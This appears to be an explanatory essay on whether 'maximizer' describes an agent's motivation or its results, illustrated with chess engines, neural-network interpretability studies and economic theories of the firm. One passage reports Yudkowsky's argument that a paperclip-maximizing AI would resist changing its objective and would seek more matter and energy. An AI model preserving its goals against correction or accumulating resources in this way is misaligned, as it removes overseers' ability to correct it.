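# What makes an agent a maximizer: its motivation or the outcomes it achieves

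## What does it mean to call an agent a maximizer?

A maximizer is an agent that makes choices to get as much of some quantity as possible. Economists model firms as maximizers of profit, decision theorists model rational people as maximizers of expected utility (utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome), and programmers write software to maximize a score. The term can mean an agent that gets the most possible, or one that aims for the most but may fall well short because it knows too little or has too little time to think. The two meanings are equivalent only for an agent that never errs.

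For example, in the fifth game of the 2026 World Chess Championship in Geneva, on 29 November, the defending champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, had a position he only needed to hold for a draw. On move 31, with just under eight minutes on his clock, he offered his opponent, Javokhir Sindarov, a trade of queens that left Gukesh in a losing endgame of rooks and pawns. Gukesh said afterwards that he had thought he was "completely fine" and had missed the rook endgame, according to Outlook India's *‘Thought I Was Completely Fine’*. Sindarov thought any other move should have held. The grandmaster Peter Svidler explained in Hindustan Times' *World Chess Championship* that a player makes this mistake when he calculates some lines, finds that they all end in positions he thinks he can hold, and does not see how the move loses.

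Gukesh lost again the next day, in 25 moves. ETV Bharat's *Game 6 Gukesh vs Sindarov* (2026) reported that he said after the game that he could repeat moves and go home with a draw, but that he will play on when he sees the potential to. He wants to win but lost, so calling him a maximizer of match points is wrong if the word describes the outcomes he achieves, though it may well be right if it describes his motivation.

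### Agents, objectives and expected value

An agent here is anything that selects among options, whether a person, a firm or a program. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings and acting on them. They deliberately make the definition broad enough to include a clock, which moves its hands but perceives nothing. An option is anything the agent could do at the moment of choice, including things it never thinks of.

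The objective is the quantity that the agent is said to maximize. For Russell and Norvig, an outside observer sets it by choosing a measure of performance, and the agent need not represent that measure. A calculator's square-root routine gives correct answers without storing the goal of being correct anywhere. Observers can choose the measure badly. A cleaning agent scored on how much dirt it removes can do well by carrying dirt in each morning and cleaning it up. The objective needs stating in chess, too. Outlook India's *Javokhir Sindarov Takes World Chess Championship Lead After Gukesh’s Costly Queen Trade* noted that Gukesh lost the fifth game while trying to draw. Trying to draw makes no sense if his objective was the number of games won, but it does if his objective was match points, since a draw earns half a point and a win earns one.

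A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. Russell and Norvig picture it as a table with one entry for every possible history of perceptions. For chess, the table would need about 35^100 entries, so working policies are compact programs that compute an entry when the agent needs it.

Expected value is the average of the possible payoffs of an option, each weighted by its probability. Byron, in *Satisficing and Maximizing*, gives the usual formula, which for an option a with possible outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on comes to:

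EV(a) = P(o₁ | a) × V(o₁) + P(o₂ | a) × V(o₂) + …

Here P(o₁ | a) is the probability of the first outcome if the agent takes a, and V(o₁) is what that outcome is worth. A chess move that wins half the time, draws three times in ten and otherwise loses has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65 points. Much of the disagreement about maximizers starts with whose probabilities to use, which the formula does not specify.

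### Five standards

The most demanding standard is the realized-payoff standard, under which an agent maximizes if it takes the option that turns out to have the highest payoff, whether or not luck was responsible. Russell and Norvig illustrate this with a man who crosses an empty street in Paris to greet a friend and is crushed by a cargo door that fell from an airliner at 33,000 feet. Staying on the pavement would have turned out better. They conclude that crossing was still rational, and that nobody could design an agent that always does what turns out to be right without the ability to foresee the future.

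The true-odds standard judges a choice by its expected value, calculated from the real probabilities, rather than by its actual payoff. An agent that is merely unlucky can therefore still count as a maximizer, but one that chooses a worse bet out of ignorance cannot. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, uses an urn from a well-known puzzle, Ellsberg's Paradox. The urn holds 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportion. Suppose that 180 are green. A bet that pays £1,000 on green then has a true expected value of £600, against about £333 for the same bet on red. By this standard, an agent that bets on red has failed to maximize, even though it had no way of counting the balls.

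Under the evidence standard, that agent has done nothing wrong. This standard uses the probabilities that the agent's own evidence supports, and if nothing favours green over blue, green and red each get one third. This is the classical notion of rationality in economics and philosophy. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call it perfect rationality and point out that it does not require omniscience. It does require flawless reasoning and gathering information when the information is worth having. A pedestrian who steps into a busy road without looking is not excused by having seen no truck, because he could have looked. *Bounded Rationality* gives an example of the reasoning required. Someone offers you £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, and you have ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic you already accept, so a perfect reasoner collects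 the money, though most people do not.

No physical agent meets the evidence standard outside trivial settings, because computing takes time. Russell and Subramanian remark that a program that reasons its way to the right chess move may take 10^50 times too long. The best-program standard, technically called bounded optimality, takes this limit into account. An agent meets it by running the program that performs best, averaged over the situations it may face, among all the programs its machine could run. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, explains that the standard always has a solution, because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, and one of them, or a small group tied for best, does better than the rest.

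The own-estimate standard is the most lenient. An agent meets it if, among the options it has considered, it takes the one it expects to yield most. Its estimate may be poor, and it may have overlooked the best option, like the shopper in *Bounded Rationality* who forgets to buy soap, though buying it was possible and better by the shopper's own standards. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, applies this standard to an imagined AI system whose only objective is the number of paperclips. The system always prefers whichever of two evaluated actions it expects to lead to more paperclips. Yudkowsky allows that such an agent may be a bounded maximizer rather than an objective maximizer, which takes the action that is actually best. The economist Herbert Simon had earlier written in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that theory needed a kind of rational behaviour compatible with the information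 and computing capacity that organisms actually have. His own proposal, the satisficer, takes the first option it judges good enough, so it need not maximize even by its own estimate.

Gukesh's queen trade lost a game he could have drawn, so it fails on realized payoff. It also fails on the true odds, since Sindarov said he was certain of winning once he saw the move. Chess hides nothing from the players, so a flawless reasoner would have found the lost endgame, and the trade fails the evidence standard too. It may pass by Gukesh's own estimate, but his remarks establish only that he judged the move safe, not that he ranked it above the others he had looked at. One move cannot show whether he was running the best program his brain allows, but his own account of the loss is relevant. He blamed the time he had spent in the opening (close to 70 minutes on three moves, by Hindustan Times' count),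 which is a fault in how he spreads his thinking over a game.

### Four options and four different answers

A single choice can have a different best option under each standard. Suppose an agent faces four options, with payoffs in pounds. Option A is a lottery ticket with a one in ten chance of paying 100, and it would in fact win. Option B pays 100 if a ball drawn from an urn is green. Sixty of the hundred balls are green, but the agent's evidence supports a chance of only 40 per cent, and the ball drawn would in fact be blue. Option C is a contract that pays 30 now and a further sum later. On the agent's evidence, the later sum is equally likely to be 20 or 30. It is in fact 20, but the agent adds up the payments in a hurry and leaves it out. Option D is 45 in cash.

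| Option | Realized payoff | True expected value | Evidence-based expected value | Agent's quick estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 55 | 30 |
| D | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Option A is best by realized payoff, B by the true odds, C by the evidence, and D by the agent's own estimate. An agent that takes the cash (D) is therefore a maximizer only by its own estimate. An agent that takes the lottery ticket (A) ends up richest, although the ticket has the lowest expected value by every calculation. A and B differ because of luck, B and C because of missing information, and C and D because of an addition error. The result also depends on which options the agent notices. If it had overlooked the cash, B would have been best by its own estimate.

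Repetition removes only some of these gaps. If the same four options came up a thousand times with fresh draws, the ticket would pay about 10 per round on average and the urn about 60, so the average payoffs would be close to the true expected values. Repetition alone would not correct the agent's ignorance about the urn. An agent that learned nothing and took the cash every time would get 45 per round, about 15 less than the urn would have paid on average.

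The best-program standard has no column because no single choice can pass or fail it. For any one choice, some trivial program gets the right answer. A program that always outputs "C" needs almost no computing and picks the option that the evidence favours here, but it would be worthless over a lifetime of choices. Programs are compared by their average result over many situations, and a program with a good average can still make some bad choices. Suppose that a more careful program would avoid mistakes like passing up the contract, and so gain 10 on one choice in five, but would answer too late on one choice in ten and lose 30 each time. On average it gains 2 per choice from the extra care and loses 3 from the delay, so the quick program is better. If no other program for that machine beats the quick one, an agent that runs it meets the best-program standard even though it takes the cash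 when a flawless reasoner would have chosen the contract.

Russell and Subramanian add an engineering reason, which is that a designer controls the program, and the program produces the actions and computations. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) makes the same distinction, treating bounded optimality as a property of whole programs and older notions of rationality as properties of single actions or computations.

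### From outcome to motivation

Standards for calling an agent a maximizer range from outcome to motivation. On the outcome standard, an agent is a maximizer only if its realized payoff is the best possible or close to it. On the motivational standard, it is a maximizer if it chooses what it expects to yield the most, however badly it does. Standards based on the true odds, the evidence, or the best program fall between these two.

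Observers need different information to apply different standards. Simon called behaviour substantively rational when it suits given goals within given conditions, and noted that the actor's goals are then the only thing about the actor that matters. His example is the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. Given the prices and nutritional contents of the foods, a standard calculation finds that diet, whoever the eater is. To apply the own-estimate standard, by contrast, an observer has to find out which diets the eater thought of and what the eater believed they cost. It is also possible to get the best results without estimating or wanting anything, as a table that listed the right move for every chess position would.

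Many disputes about maximizers arise because people switch between standards in this range without noticing. Byron reports a recurring one in the literature on practical reason. Critics object that maximizing expected utility requires more calculation than any human can do, so nearly everything people do would be irrational. Defenders reply that the most defensible theories speak of maximizing within constraints of time, money and cognitive resources. Both can be right, because the critics are attacking the evidence standard and the defenders hold something closer to the best-program standard.

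A related mistake is to confuse the choice with the process behind it. Some authors take the principle of maximizing expected utility to require that a person walking to the shop calculate, at every step, the expected utility of walking on, turning round or doing something unrelated. *Bounded Rationality* argues convincingly that the principle concerns which act the agent chooses, not how the agent arrives at it. Habits and settled plans may lead to the same act with much less effort. Stopping to calculate is itself an option, and because it takes time and effort, at least one of the acts being compared will generally have a higher expected utility.

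In everyday argument, people move between motivation and outcomes in fewer steps. Someone who says "It is a maximizer, so it will get what it is after" is inferring realized payoffs from the agent's own estimates. The reverse inference is "It did not get the most, so it was not after the most."

### Which predictions follow from the label

The choice of standard matters because people use the label to predict what an agent will do. Someone who calls an agent a maximizer by the realized-payoff standard predicts good results in a single case, and someone who uses the true-odds standard predicts good results on average. Neither prediction covers what the agent would do if conditions changed. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle walks on and goes through the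 motions of plugging the nest without it. The beetle gets good results in ordinary conditions, but an observer would be wrong to infer from them that it would do whatever it takes to close the nest.

The evidence standard yields very strong predictions, and some are plainly false of real agents. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in chess either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force a draw. Two perfect reasoners who cared only about the result would know which of these holds. As *Bounded Rationality* points out, they would agree to a draw, or one of them would resign, before the first move. They would never play a fifth game in which they sat for hours and the champion ran short of time. The best-program standard allows for such a game, but it implies that no other program on the same machine would do better on average than the player's own over the situations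 for which the player's program was the best.

If an agent is a maximizer by the own-estimate standard, we can predict the direction of its choices but not their success. If Gukesh was maximizing points in this sense, showing him the lost endgame before move 31 would have changed his move. Yudkowsky draws larger predictions from the same standard. A paperclip maximizer able to modify itself would not change its objective, because it would expect the change to result in fewer paperclips. It would seek matter, energy and better technology, because it would expect them to result in more. Neither prediction requires the system to be an objective maximizer, but both require it to have evaluated the actions in question and judged their effects roughly right. If it had never considered how more energy could affect its production, we would have no reason to expect it to seek any. How many paperclips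 it would end up making depends on its competence, which we can't infer from its being a maximizer in this sense.

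## Does a chess program that can lose maximize its chance of winning?

Every chess position has a best move, even when nobody can find it. This follows from Zermelo's 1913 theorem, which covers all positions, not only the starting position. A finished game has a definite result. One turn earlier, the position is won for the player to move if some move wins, drawn if no move wins but some move draws, and lost if every move loses. The same rule labels the positions one turn before those, and so on. The rules end every game eventually, after enough repetitions or enough moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the labelling reaches every position. A best move is any move that preserves the position's result. In a won position, for example, it is any move that leaves the opponent in a lost one.

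The theorem does not make the best move easy to find. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, count roughly 30 legal moves in an average position. At that rate there are 729 million lines of six half-moves and about 3.5 × 10^29 lines of twenty half-moves (ten moves by each player). A computer checking 100 million lines a second would need about seven seconds for the first and about 100 trillion years for the second. Programs can skip most lines without changing the answer, but at best this roughly doubles the depth they can reach in a given time. Chess remains unsolved in 2026. Most experts expect perfect play by both sides to end in a draw, but nobody has proved it.

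### Searching to a limited depth

A program that can't search to the end of the game stops early and estimates from there. The classic method is minimax search:

1. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on up to a fixed number of half-moves.
2. It scores each position at the end of these lines with its evaluation function. A simple one counts material, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and subtracts the opponent's total from the program's. Better ones add terms for things like the safety of the king, or use a neural network.
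3. It works backwards from these scores. Where the opponent is to move, the position gets the lowest score among those the opponent can reach. Where the program is to move, it gets the highest.
4. It plays the move with the highest score.

This is Zermelo's procedure with estimates in place of results wherever the search stops before the end of the game.

Suppose a program has two moves, M1 and M2. M2 forces a draw by repetition and scores 0 at any depth. M1 leads to a sharper game. To keep the tree small, each player has only two options at each later turn. These are the lines after M1 to a depth of four half-moves, with M1 itself as the first:

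| Opponent's reply (half-move 2) | Program's answer (half-move 3) | Scores after the opponent's two options (half-move 4) | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | +1 or +2 | +1 |
| a | d | −1 or +3 | −1 |
| b | e | +3 or +5 | +3 |
| b | f | 0 or +4 | 0 |

After reply a, the program would answer with c, which is worth +1, rather than d, which is worth −1. After reply b, it would answer with e and get +3. The opponent would therefore choose a, so M1 is worth +1. The program plays M1 because M2 is worth only 0.

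In the positions that scored +2 (after c) and +3 (after d), the opponent has given up material to expose the program's king. A search to a depth of six shows that whatever the program plays on the fifth half-move, the opponent can give checkmate on the sixth. Programs score being checkmated far below anything else, say at −1,000. The opponent can force that score after either answer to reply a, so M1 is now worth −1,000 and the program plays M2. Its rule for choosing and its evaluation function have not changed. Programmers call the mistake at depth four the horizon effect, because the mate lies just beyond the last position the program looks at.

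Against an opponent who finds the mate, the five standards give these verdicts:

| Standard | M1 at depth four | M2 at depth six |
|---|---|---|
| Realized payoff | Fails (loss) | Passes (draw) |
| True odds | Fails | Passes |
| Evidence | Fails, since the mate follows from the rules | Passes |
| Best program | Depends on the machine and the clock | Depends on the machine and the clock |
| Own estimate | Passes | Passes |

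The verdicts in the top rows depend on the opponent. Let p be the probability that the opponent finds the mate, and suppose that the program averages 0.6 points when the opponent misses it. M1 is then worth 0.6 × (1 − p) points, which is more than M2's half point if p is below one in six. Against a beginner, M1 could well be the better choice by the true odds. The program at depth four would then have made the right choice for a bad reason, and the program at depth six would have made the wrong one because minimax scores each move as if the opponent will always find the best reply. If the program also had good evidence that its opponent was a beginner, M2 would fail the evidence standard too.

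Whether a program meets the best-program standard depends on how much time the extra depth takes. Searching six half-moves deep instead of four multiplies the number of lines by 900. A program that stops at four is not the best the machine could run if there is time for the deeper search, but otherwise it may be the best available, despite its loss after M1. Real programs rarely fix the depth in advance. They search one half-move deep, then two, then three, and play the best move found when time runs out. Russell and Subramanian cite this technique, called iterative deepening, as a simple case of a program controlling its own deliberation.

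### Score, chance of winning or result

Both choices count as maximizing by the program's own estimate, but it is unclear what the program is estimating. It could be pursuing a high evaluation score, a high chance of winning, or the best result.

Suppose a minimax program can either win the opponent's queen, for a score of +9, or force checkmate in three moves. It will force checkmate, whereas a program that pursued material for its own sake would take the queen and go on collecting pieces. The minimax program uses its material count only where it can't see how the game ends, so it is more natural to read the result of the game as its objective and the score as an estimate of that result. One could also say that the program maximizes a score in which checkmate happens to be worth 1,000. This describes the same behaviour, but it doesn't explain why no amount of material ever outweighs a mate.

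That reading has a limit, because an ordinary minimax program can't detect a bad estimate. If its formula valued knights at 6, it would make losing trades to keep its knights, game after game, until a programmer changed the number. It would still play any checkmate it found. So it pursues the actual result only when its search reaches the end of the game, and otherwise a high score from a flawed formula.

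A program also usually prefers a mate in three to a mate in five. Both lines win by force, so neither the result nor the chance of winning explains this preference. Its purpose is to make the program progress, and one of the neural networks below is an example of what can happen without it.

The chance of winning and the result are different quantities, although people often use "chance of winning" loosely for both. M2 forces a draw, so it has no chance of winning. M1 has some chance against any opponent who might miss the mate. A program that literally maximized its chance of winning would therefore play M1 even after seeing the mate. A minimax program plays M2 because it looks for the best result it can guarantee, and a draw is better than a loss. Some programs have a setting called contempt, which scores a draw below 0 so that the program avoids draws against weaker opponents. The need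 for a separate setting suggests that ordinary minimax does not pursue wins as such.

It is sometimes impossible to tell from a program's moves which quantity it maximizes. Ruoss and colleagues convert scores into win percentages with a formula from the chess website Lichess, in which a centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

A lead of one pawn gives about 59 per cent, three pawns 75 per cent and nine pawns 96 per cent. A higher score always gives a higher percentage. Minimax only compares scores to see which is higher, so a program that used percentages throughout would play the same moves as one that used pawns.

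The unit does matter to a program that averages. Suppose one move leaves the program three pawns ahead for certain, and another is equally likely to leave it nine ahead or one behind. In pawns the second move is better, with an average of +4 against +3. In win percentages the first is better, at 75 against about 69. Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its effort on promising moves and averages the values of the positions it reaches. Its network forecasts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) combines these into the expected number of points, P(win) + ½ × P(draw). A program that chooses moves by this value comes closer to maximizing expected value as decision theorists use the term, but it doesn't maximize its chance of winning, because it would choose a certain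 draw over a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing.

### Tablebases and solved checkers

A tablebase gives perfect results without any deliberation during the game. Programmers build one by starting from every checkmate with only a few pieces on the board, working backwards as in Zermelo's proof, and storing the result of each position. Commonly used tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. To choose a move, a program looks up the positions that its legal moves lead to and picks one with the best stored result.

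Judged by its own estimates, the program is a maximizer in a thin sense, since it compares the values it assigns to moves and picks the highest. A table listing the program's move for every position would play identically without comparing anything. Someone who judges by motivation has to either deny that the table is a maximizer or attribute its builders' aims to it.

Even a perfect table need not maximize the chance of winning. In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw has the same stored result, though some are much harder for the opponent to answer correctly. If the table recorded only wins, draws and losses, the program could also have trouble finishing won games, because every winning move would look equally good and it could shuffle its pieces without getting closer to mate. Tablebases therefore also store a measure of distance, such as the number of moves to mate.

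Checkers shows how far this approach can go in a whole game. In 2007, after a computation that had begun in 1989, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They built a database of endings with up to ten pieces and searched forward from the start until the lines they needed reached it, so they didn't have to label all of the roughly 5 × 10^20 positions. A program that follows their proof can't lose from the starting position, but it has no such guarantee from a midgame position that the proof didn't need. The proof also doesn't show how to beat a weak player. The program therefore guarantees the best result that a perfect opponent would allow, but may win fewer games against beginners than a program that sets traps.

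### Networks that play without search

A neural network can play chess well without listing any lines of play. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from Lichess and used the engine Stockfish to estimate the win percentage after each legal move in each position. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. The largest, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Its blitz rating was 2895 against people on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues call the 2895 rating grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues prefer "master", because online ratings are much higher than over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls. Their caution seems right, given the gap of almost 600 points between the two blitz ratings.

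Ruoss and colleagues compared several ways to turn predictions into moves, two of which are relevant here. A network that imitates moves takes a position and estimates how likely Stockfish would be to choose each move. The program then plays the most probable move. A network that predicts values takes a position and a move and predicts the win percentage after that move, as probabilities over 128 ranges. The program uses these probabilities to calculate an expected win percentage for each legal move and plays the move with the highest one.

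In tests with small networks of 9 million parameters, value prediction solved 83.3 per cent of puzzles and imitation solved 65.7 per cent. Value prediction matched Stockfish's first choice in 63.0 per cent of positions, compared with 56.7 per cent for imitation. These figures are weak evidence that comparing values is the better way to choose a move, because the value network learned from many more examples. Each position yields about 30 move values but only one best move. When Ruoss and colleagues trained the networks on equal amounts of data, they found that the extra data had largely explained the lead.

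The two networks can choose different moves even when given the same information. Suppose there is a 45 per cent chance that a sacrifice is sound, and it wins if sound and loses otherwise. Two quiet moves each give a win percentage of 60 whether or not the sacrifice is sound. Stockfish would play the sacrifice if it is sound, and otherwise would be about equally likely to play either quiet move. The imitator plays the sacrifice because it is the most probable Stockfish move, at 45 per cent against about 27 for each quiet move. The value network plays a quiet move because its win percentage is 60, compared with 45 for the sacrifice.

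By the own-estimate standard, the value network is clearly a maximizer, because it estimates how well each legal move will turn out and its program plays the move with the highest estimate. The imitator's numbers predict which move Stockfish would choose, so picking the largest is not maximizing expected points. The two networks are much closer by the outcome standard, since neither matches Stockfish's choice in more than about two-thirds of positions.

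The value network also shows how an agent can maximize its own estimate and still fail to win from a winning position. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score. Ruoss and colleagues recorded every such case as 100 per cent, so the network didn't learn to distinguish a quick mate from a slow one. In one game against a person, their smallest network had a mate in three but played a move that led to mate in five. Since it keeps no record of its plan, it might start a different winning line on the next move, and then another. Ruoss and colleagues found that it sometimes drew or even lost from overwhelming positions. To fix this, they let Stockfish choose whenever the five best moves all had win percentages above 99. The network also sees only the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat the position for a third time and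 allow a draw. They set the value of any such move to 50 per cent.

An unfamiliar game is a harder test of the estimates. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of the same size and tested it on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. The network adapted its strategy to some extent, but it played worse than programs that search. The gap was smaller in games against Lichess users.

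A network's objective could also be what people train it to do. Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, point out that Ruoss and colleagues set out to compress a search program into a network rather than to get the strongest play. The Leela network also learned from search, and Miłosz and colleagues argue that copying a search is a poor proxy for winning without one. An engine that searches can try a move and reject it, while a network alone has to commit. They therefore trained the released Leela network further on games against itself, rewarding results. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on puzzles had risen from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, and its playing strength was the same or slightly higher. A control that they trained from the same starting network on puzzles alone improved most at tactics but lost about 260 rating points.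 The choice of reward thus changed how the network played, but neither reward put an explicit comparison of outcomes into the program that chooses the move.

### Look-ahead inside a network

A network that runs no explicit search could still have learned to weigh consequences internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela's policy network, the part that proposes moves. On its own, this network is an imitator, trained to match how often a tree search visits each move.

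They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded those that a weaker network could solve, to leave positions in which simple rules of thumb would probably fail. They also discarded those that Leela got wrong, which left 22,500. In one example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, something in the network should represent the rook's move to h4 while Leela is choosing the knight's move to g6. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board, so they could look for this.

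The first test altered the board slightly, in a way that changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. Jenner and colleagues then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced its internal numbers for one square with those from the altered board. They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the right move and the combined probability of all the others. In the tenth layer, replacing the numbers for the square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Leaving out the altered square and the one the first move lands on, the largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55.

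The second test examined how information travels between squares. One component in the twelfth layer often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million like it in the network, lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In the third test, Jenner and colleagues trained a simple program to read the player's next move from Leela's internal numbers. It found the right destination square 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a network whose numbers were random.

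These results are good evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it in choosing the present one. They don't establish that it does so in every position, since Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles that were likely to require looking ahead. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, as it did in only 17 per cent of the puzzles. More importantly for whether Leela is a maximizer, the tests followed a single line of play, and an agent could follow one line to a good end without comparing it to another.

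Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested directly whether Leela compares lines of play. He chose 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, between which Leela was evenly split. Disturbing the square of the later move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other, as one would expect if both lines affected the choice. He also found traces of moves five and seven half-moves ahead, though those at seven were faint. Cruz acknowledges that his methods can't distinguish real planning from elaborate pattern matching. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a later Leela network and found that its two leading moves in a position relied on largely separate sets of internal features, with an overlap of about 7 per cent. This is consistent with the network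 working out several candidate moves in parallel, but it doesn't show that the network compares their outcomes.

Unlike a minimax program, these networks don't always favour an immediate checkmate. Lin and colleagues analysed a position in which White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent, below the 35.8 per cent it gave a pawn capture. When the researchers removed a white pawn irrelevant to the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7 per cent. A minimax program that looked even one half-move ahead would have played the mate with or without that pawn. One position doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that the network has no built-in rule that puts checkmate first.

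In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found many more cases in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. After each layer, they read off the move the network would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer ranked the right move first, but the final output ranked another move above it. Look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. The right move was usually a sacrifice, and in about two thirds of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

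The network also has a second output, which predicts the result of the game from a given position. In 97.0 per cent of these puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose, so the network did not choose the move with the best predicted result. Sandmann and colleagues also tested these puzzles with the search that produces Leela's training targets. The search put an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits on the right move, so the training objective was not at fault.

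However, the policy output is not computed from the predicted result. Only the full engine combines the two, by searching, and with enough search it found the right moves in these puzzles. The engine comes much closer to maximizing its own estimate of the result than the policy network does playing alone.

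## What is the case for judging by outcomes?

An observer can apply the outcome standard to a person, a firm or a program without knowing how any of them decides, which is its main attraction. Researchers needed only a record of Leela's games to learn how well it plays, but they had to examine the internal numbers of its network to learn whether it compares the results of its moves. Results are also what matters to most people who deal with an agent, such as a firm's investors, whose returns depend on its profits whatever its managers were aiming for.

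### Firms that survive without maximizing

Economists had a practical reason to look at results, because real managers can't foresee their costs and sales well enough to choose the most profitable prices and output, as textbook theory described. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, distinguished maximum profit, which is the largest profit that any of the firm's available actions would have brought, from profit maximization, which is a rule for choosing an action in advance. He argued that the rule is meaningless under uncertainty. Suppose one investment has a higher average return but could lose a lot, while another has a lower average and a narrower range. Neither is "the maximum", because either could turn out better than the other, so a manager needs some further criterion to prefer one range of outcomes. Alchian rejected expected value as that criterion because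 an average leaves out the spread. Decision theorists usually account for the spread by averaging utility instead of money, so that a large loss counts for more than an equal gain.

In Alchian's account, a firm survives if it makes positive profits, however it earned them. Profits go to firms that do better than their actual competitors, just as the prize in a race goes to the fastest runner even if all the runners loaf. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still going, and an observer might call them wise or efficient, though they were merely lucky. If the petrol stations moved to another road, different travellers would keep going, even though nobody had changed route.

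An economist who knows which roads have petrol stations can predict where the traffic will be without knowing anything about the drivers, because those on other roads will run out of petrol. Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise, and every employer truthfully says in a survey that he doesn't adjust his workforce in response. Firms that use less labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour.

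Alchian wrote that motivation and foresight are sufficient but not necessary, and he described firms pursuing profits by copying successful rivals and by trial and error. In his account, surviving firms need not earn the highest profit available. Trial and error may leave a firm like a near-sighted grasshopper that has climbed to the top of one rock in a mound but might have to go down again to reach the top of the mound. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, read him as holding that firms do not and cannot operate as rational profit maximizers, although economists can model them as if they did.

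Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, made that "as if" famous. His best-known example is an expert billiard player, whose shots we could predict very well by supposing that he knows the formulas for the paths of the balls, judges the angles accurately and calculates at lightning speed. He does none of this, and may say that he just figures out where to aim. But he is an expert only if his shots come close to the ones the formulas give. In the same way, Friedman held that in a wide range of circumstances, firms behave as if they were trying to maximize their expected returns and knew everything needed to succeed. A firm whose habits happen to match this behaviour will prosper and expand, while one whose habits don't will tend to lose resources.

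Friedman claimed only that the hypothesis predicts well, so a businessman's report that he sets prices by average cost is no evidence against it. The hypothesis concerns expected returns. Friedman did not claim that firms solve equations or get the highest profit possible, and in a footnote he agreed with Alchian that nobody can deliberately maximize profits in advance. So even this version of the outcome standard uses the language of motivation, as shorthand for a pattern in what firms do.

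Survival is weak evidence that a firm maximizes profit. Suppose three bakeries could each earn £1,000 a week with the best prices and recipes, but the first earns £200, the second earns £100 and the third loses £50. The third closes, and the other two stay open far below the maximum. Competition pushes them closer to it only if a better baker arrives or one of them finds an improvement. The economist Sidney Winter raised two objections to Alchian's argument. He said that if a firm maximizes profits without doing so consciously, other firms can't learn how it did it, and that selection has little force where competition is weak. Friedman also cited countless applications of the hypothesis in which its predictions had not failed, but he conceded that this evidence is extremely hard to document. The economists give a good reason to ignore motives when predicting how an industry will respond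 to a change, but a much weaker reason to call any one firm a maximizer.

### Optimization power

Survival is a pass-or-fail test, and a firm can pass it with mediocre results. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to grade results. An observer ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and finds the share of them that are at least as good as the one the agent reached. Then:

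optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

Optimization power is measured in bits, and each extra bit corresponds to halving the share. If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the agent reaches the best one, the share is 1/1,024, or 2^−10, so the optimization power is 10 bits. If it reaches the fourth best, the share is 4/1,024, or 2^−8, so the optimization power is 8 bits.

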